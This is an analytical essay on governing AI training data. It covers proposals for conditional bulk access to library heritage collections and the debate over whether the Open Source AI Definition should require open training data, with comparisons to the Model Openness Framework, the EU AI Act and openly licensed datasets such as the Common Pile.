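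Keller scores these options on open access, equal treatment and economic sustainability. For bulk downloads, conditional access does better than uniform terms on sustainability, worse on equal treatment and no better on openness. The choice therefore depends on how much weight a library gives to its finances. Keller argues that uniform terms would in practice mean almost unrestricted bulk access, and that conditional access limits equal treatment only to a degree, because the other two routes stay open to all.

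Keller's example is the Institutional Data Initiative, which offers 983,000 public domain books in bulk for non-commercial use and invites companies to negotiate other terms, including payment. He acknowledges that charging for such material breaks with the long-standing practice of providing public domain works free to everyone on equal terms, but argues that the library claims no new rights in the books and charges only for large-scale delivery.

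### Gatekeepers and the developer called Marwa

In his essay, Hansen objects to libraries and archives making access depend on what a user intends to do. He mainly criticizes a University of Virginia protocol that is much stricter than Keller's proposal. The protocol requires an AI developer to be able to trace the influence of archival items through a trained model, and it allows the archive to demand the model's destruction later. Hansen argues that the tracing requirement is effectively a ban because no current technology can meet it.

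Several of Hansen's objections also apply to milder schemes. A library that sells access has a financial reason to restrict free access, since free material gives it no bargaining power. To charge companies, it must find out who its users are. Small companies may give up on paperwork that large ones have lawyers to handle. Scrupulous researchers will obey the rules while others carry on scraping. Hansen prefers neutral technical measures, such as rate limits, and better infrastructure for large-scale access, and he offers Wikimedia Enterprise as a model.

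Farzaneh Badii raised a related objection in *No One Should Control The Internet After AI*. Keller summarises it in Open Future's *Beyond Control and Compensation* (2026), his reply to both critics. Badii imagines Marwa, a researcher with few resources who is building an AI application. Logins, contracts and institutional approval would shut her out, along with many independent developers and researchers in the Global South. According to Keller, Badii would manage server load regardless of who the user is or what the data is for. She accepts Wikimedia Enterprise because it adds a service and leaves the existing content open.

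Keller replies that his proposal has the same structure. In the first layer, the existing collections stay open, and anyone can query them by software within a rate limit. The second layer is new infrastructure for bulk downloads and very heavy use, and only there would conditions apply. He then sets out four design principles:

1. Terms depend on an organisation's size and capacity, not on whether its purpose is commercial.
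2. The institution publishes standard terms and does not negotiate case by case.
3. Research institutions, civil society organisations and open source projects automatically qualify for a free tier that is simple to use.
4. Large companies contribute to the upkeep of the resource, and the institution does not treat the scheme as a source of profit.

The first two principles are real concessions. The December paper separated commercial from non-commercial use and allowed case-by-case approval. Its main example, the Institutional Data Initiative, does not meet the new standard on either point. The reply also answers Hansen's complaint about impossible conditions, since it does not require developers to trace data through a model or destroy a model on demand.

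Keller's answer about Marwa is weaker. He argues that a small-scale developer needs only the first layer, and that anyone who can use a whole collection must have substantial computing power and institutional backing. But someone might need a complete collection to pick out the texts in one small language, which takes far less computing power than training a large model. If she works alone and her application is not open source, she fits none of the three groups Keller lists for the free tier. He does say the tier must be accessible without institutional backing, so the gap looks fixable, but the published terms would have to cover people like her.

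The December paper defends rules against resharing bulk data, because otherwise one user could download a collection and publish it for everyone else. An open source project that accepted such a rule could train on the data for free but could not release its full training set.

Keller argues that companies will choose a reliable bulk service over scraping because it is more efficient, and cites Wikimedia Enterprise as proof. The evidence is mixed. Some of the largest companies do pay for the service, but crawler traffic has risen since 2024, by which time the service had existed for several years. In July 2026 *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* reported that the Wikimedia Foundation was slowing down certain scrapers. Technical defences are also costly and incomplete. Hansen describes how librarians at the University of North Carolina moved from simple blocking to commercial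 firewalls and browser checks, while the crawlers disguised themselves in new ways at each stage.

Keller wants contributions to cover costs rather than generate profit, but a library that relies on them to pay for digitisation still has a reason to make its free layer less convenient. In his December paper, he acknowledges that institutions may need technical limits on mass downloading from ordinary pages to steer heavy users to the bulk service. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether such a limit protects the server or the revenue. Publishing the limits and the traffic figures behind them would make misuse of the limits easier to detect, though this is not among his four principles.

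Heritage collections may also be harder to sell than Wikipedia. Editors change Wikipedia constantly, so customers have a reason to keep paying for an up-to-date feed. A scanned newspaper from 1890 stays the same, and a developer who copied it once for training has little reason to pay again. Keller leaves open whether the model can earn meaningful sums from European heritage data, and says institutions would have to pool their efforts to find out.

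## Does open source AI require open training data?

OSI released the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. The most disputed question during its drafting was whether a model can be open source if its developer cannot publish the full training set.

The definition starts from four freedoms borrowed from free software. Anyone may use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To study and modify a system, people need the "preferred form to make modifications". For an ordinary program, this is the source code that programmers write and edit. For a machine learning system, the Open Source Initiative requires three things:

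- *Code:* everything that trains and runs the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under a licence OSI approves.
- *Parameters:* the model's weights and other settings, under terms OSI approves.
- *Data information:* enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information has three parts. The developer must describe all the training data, including data that can't be shared, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also provide two lists, one of all publicly available training data and one of all training data that others can get from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The text does not require the developer to supply the data itself.

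OSI has not replaced version 1.0 of the definition. In October 2026 it held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, described in OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). On 1 December the site menu on OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026) page still listed version 1.0.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) often describes a stricter rule than the one it adopted. OSI writes in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that open training data "must be shared". In *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, lists the full data set as a requirement "unless legally impossible". Under that rule, the dispute would concern only data that developers cannot lawfully republish. But OSI's definition has no such clause, and the FAQ does not amend it, so a developer who used openly licensed data could comply by describing it and saying where to find it.

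### Why critics count data as source

The case for requiring open data has three premises. First, open source must let people study and modify a system. Second, to do so, they need its source, in the form its developers would use to change it. Third, the source of a machine learning system includes its training data, because a model's behaviour comes largely from the data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. OSI accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

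Paul Barker, in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*, defends the third premise with a practical test. To find out how a model would differ without a certain group of sources, someone would remove them, retrain the model and compare the results. If they had to start from a similar data set instead of the original, they could not tell whether a difference came from the missing sources or from some other mismatch between the two sets. An academic on OSI's forum similarly argued that researchers who change both the training method and the data cannot credit an improvement to the method.

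OSI answers that even a model's creators struggle to reproduce a training run, so having the exact data would not guarantee the exact model. This weakens Barker's demand for an identical copy but not his test, because a researcher with the data can train several times and measure how much the results vary by chance.

Critics add that outsiders need the data to audit a model. A description may reveal that a medical data set contains few women, but outsiders cannot find mislabelled scans from the description or check whether the developer wrote it honestly. Access to the data also protects users if a company closes, since others could rebuild and maintain the model.

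Another concern is openwashing, the practice of presenting something as more open than it is. In *The Missing Third Leg*, a forum critic named Sam gives the example of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. OpenAI released its code and weights under an open source licence, but almost none of its training data. Sam says this is the kind of system OSI wanted to certify, and suggests a lesser label such as "Open Source AI Lite". Sam also notes that OpenAI withheld the code for preparing the data, which weakens the example because that alone would make Whisper fail version 1.0. However, a developer could publish all the code and a thorough description of the data and still keep every recording private.

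Some critics fear that the Open Source AI Definition will weaken the term "open source" beyond AI. Bradley Kühn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that its release was a moment software freedom advocates had feared for decades. A reader comment on the news site LWN quotes Tom Callaway's warning that a "loophole" for data would devalue the term everywhere else.

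### What developers need and what the law allows

OSI's first reply is based on how developers modify AI systems. During the drafting, volunteers examined existing systems and rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modification than the data sets. Most people adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished weights a little further on new data, and they can do this without the original data.

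Sam disputes the exercise, saying that a plain count of the votes favoured requiring training data and that OSI later conceded the results were never meant to be scientific or representative. Even an undisputed vote on what people need to modify a system would be little evidence of what they need to study it. OSI itself writes that openly shared data is the best way to let users study a system, so the critics' third premise is much stronger for studying a model than for modifying it.

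The other reply is legal. In *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, Felix Reda considers web texts whose owners have neither opted out nor granted a licence. The EU's text and data mining exceptions let developers copy these texts for training but not republish them. If open source models had to come with their data, only developers of closed models could use these exceptions. Public domain material is not always safe either, because material posted online must be lawful wherever people can access it. The earliest version of Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the United States, but Reda says Germany still protects it under an 1892 treaty. Reda is GitHub's director of developer policy, so he has a professional interest in the outcome, but his distinction between copying and republishing is sound.

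The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* cites EleutherAI's Pythia models. They were trained on the Pile, which went offline after a copyright complaint, although it appears to be legal to share in Japan. OSI asks whether a model in this position would be open source only in Japan, or would lose its open source status when the data disappeared. One participant in Sam's discussion accepted that it would lose its status, as a Linux distribution would if the server holding its source code failed. OSI also points to federated learning, in which hospitals or phones train a shared model without pooling their data, so there is no combined data set to publish.

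These objections show that a data requirement would have drawbacks, but they do not refute the claim that data is source. A software company that cannot publish its source code because a supplier owns part of it may have a good excuse, but its program is still not open source. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control software, takes this view of AI. According to the news site FOSS Force (2025), the foundation would call a model trained on withheld medical records nonfree, but might still excuse using it to diagnose disease if the software components are free and users can retrain the model.

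OSI's best answer is that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche while closed developers trained on the same contested material in secret. So while the Free Software Foundation wants the label to show users which freedoms they have, OSI also wants it to help open developers compete.

The forum post *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposes a compromise under which developers would have to use data that others can access, even if it has no open licence. This would allow Common Crawl but exclude private medical records. One reply supports a similar rule but points out that it would not give third parties such as Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, the right to redistribute the data.

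### Tarkowski and Keller's answer

Tarkowski and Keller responded four days after the release, in Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). They call the lack of an open data requirement "the correct choice" from the perspective of AI developers. They argue that openly licensed material is too limited in volume and variety for large models, and that developers' preferred ways of modifying a model do not depend on it.

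Tarkowski and Keller then consider people who work on open data, for whom sharing is a goal in itself. These advocates see the omission of a training data requirement as a form of openwashing, because it signals that AI can be open while its data is closed. Some also hope a requirement would persuade developers to share more. Tarkowski and Keller think this depends on whether people have much data that they could share openly but don't.

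They would have preferred either a tiered standard that recognised open data as the highest level without excluding everything else, or a different name for OSI's definition, with "open source" reserved for systems whose training data is also openly licensed. They accept that data is not exactly equivalent to source code, but argue that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy, and that training data is the component most like a source. They therefore support OSI's decision as a rule for developers but object to calling the result "open source".

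The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) requires the full training code and a complete account of the data. Tarkowski and Keller understate this when they write that the definition corresponds to what many observers call open weights models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, whatever the developer discloses about the data and code, though in the same analysis they praise it for making openwashing easy to identify.

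In the 2025 white paper, Tarkowski reports broad agreement that an open system needs transparent data, but says it is unresolved whether the data sets must also be open. He presents the arguments on both sides, then turns to increasing the supply of well-governed data. He does not repeat the proposal to reserve the name, but that is not evidence that he changed his mind. He wrote the paper in partnership with OSI, and Maffulli was one of its co-designers.

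### Four models under three standards

The tiered standard Tarkowski and Keller had in mind is the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Its three classes, from least to most complete, are Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. Every class requires a data card, which describes the data, but only Open Science requires the data sets themselves.

The first three developers in the table release their code, weights and documentation on open terms. The open data requirement is the strict version, under which all training data must be open data.

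| Model | OSAID 1.0 | Open data requirement | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data released as open data | Passes | Passes | Open Science |
| Trained on copyrighted web pages that the developer lists but cannot republish | Passes if the list and description are detailed enough | Fails | Open Tooling at most |
| Trained on hospital records that the developer describes but cannot share | Passes if another team could build an equivalent system | Fails | Open Tooling at most |
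| Open weights, undisclosed data | Fails | Fails | No class without a data card |

A list of training web pages that meets OSI's requirement can become less useful over time, because sites change or disappear. OSI acknowledges that public data can degrade in this way. A researcher who follows the list two years later may collect a rather different data set.

OSI expects the description of the hospital records to be good enough for another hospital to create a data set with the same structure from its own patients. The second hospital could then reuse the method, but the description would not let anyone check the original records. If the second hospital's patients are older or sicker, the new model may also behave differently. The definition does not specify how close a "substantially equivalent" system must be.

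Volunteers tested real systems against the definition during its drafting. Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from LLM360 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. OSI does not certify individual systems, so these results are only illustrations.

The white paper mentions critics' concern that Google's Gemma could qualify as open source even though it comes without its training data. The Gemma models available at the time would not meet the OSAID, because Google had published the weights but not the full training code or a complete account of the data, and its terms prohibited certain uses. Google could not avoid these requirements by offering only "open source weights", because the definition applies the same conditions to weights as to whole systems.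 The critics object that Google could meet the definition without releasing the data, by publishing the missing code and data information and changing its terms.

Google trained some Gemma models partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argues that even with its training data released, such a model should not count as open source unless the developer also releases the larger model.

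### What the EU's AI Act requires

The label also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open source general-purpose models from some duties to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. To qualify, a provider must use a free and open source licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but it does not have to release the training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

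Even exempt providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Providers must name the main public data sets they used and describe other sources in general terms. For scraped material, they must list the top 10% of web domains by volume of content. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027.

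The summary has to give much less detail than the OSAID's data information. A reader could learn from it that a newspaper's website was a major source, but not which articles the developer took or how it filtered them. A model can therefore count as open source under the Act but still fail OSI's definition. Jordan Maris, OSI's EU policy analyst, argued in the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that companies building on a model need this kind of detail to check for bias, copyright problems and tampered data.

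### How far open data can go

The practical case against an open data requirement depends on how good a model can be when trained without contested material. A participant in OSI's forum discussion *Training data access* predicted that a strict rule would leave few models apart from toys and research projects of limited use. Barker was equally pessimistic about how many models would qualify, but argued that if no large language model can meet the requirement, none should be called open source.

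The Common Pile has since shown that they were too pessimistic. EleutherAI and its partners released this collection of eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text in June 2025. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter language models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The developers report that these models perform about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained with similar computing power on text that was not all openly licensed. The Common Pile combines about 30 sources, many of which already existed, so the shortage was partly due to open text not having been collected and cleaned.

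But Llama 2 was two years old by then, and developers were training newer small models on well over 10 trillion tokens. The Comma models show that open text is enough to train a useful model, but not that a model trained this way can compete with the best.

Institutional Books, the Institutional Data Initiative's collection of public domain volumes, adds about 242 billion tokens from Harvard's library. The terms of this edition bar commercial use, so it is not open data in the strict sense. Under the OSAID, a developer could train on it and tell others where to request it. A strict open data requirement would exclude the resulting model unless the same books were available elsewhere on open terms.

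OLMo is weaker evidence that open data is enough. In its 2025 report, OSI cited the project as an example of models trained entirely on open data sets. But a year earlier, OSI had written that Dolma, the text collection behind OLMo, appeared to have the same legal uncertainties as the Pile. Lambert, whose institute made Dolma, said that only part of it was clear of copyright and privacy questions. Anyone can download Dolma, which helps with auditing and replication, but that does not make all the text in it openly licensed.

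Other developers use text whose owners have permitted training, or at least not refused it. Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, was released by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Its developers removed material from websites that had blocked AI crawlers, including copies collected before the block, and still trained on 15 trillion tokens. GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model, uses material from news publishers that agreed to take part. Neither approach makes the text open data, because a website doesn't grant a licence by leaving crawlers unblocked, and a publisher can allow training without letting others republish its archive.
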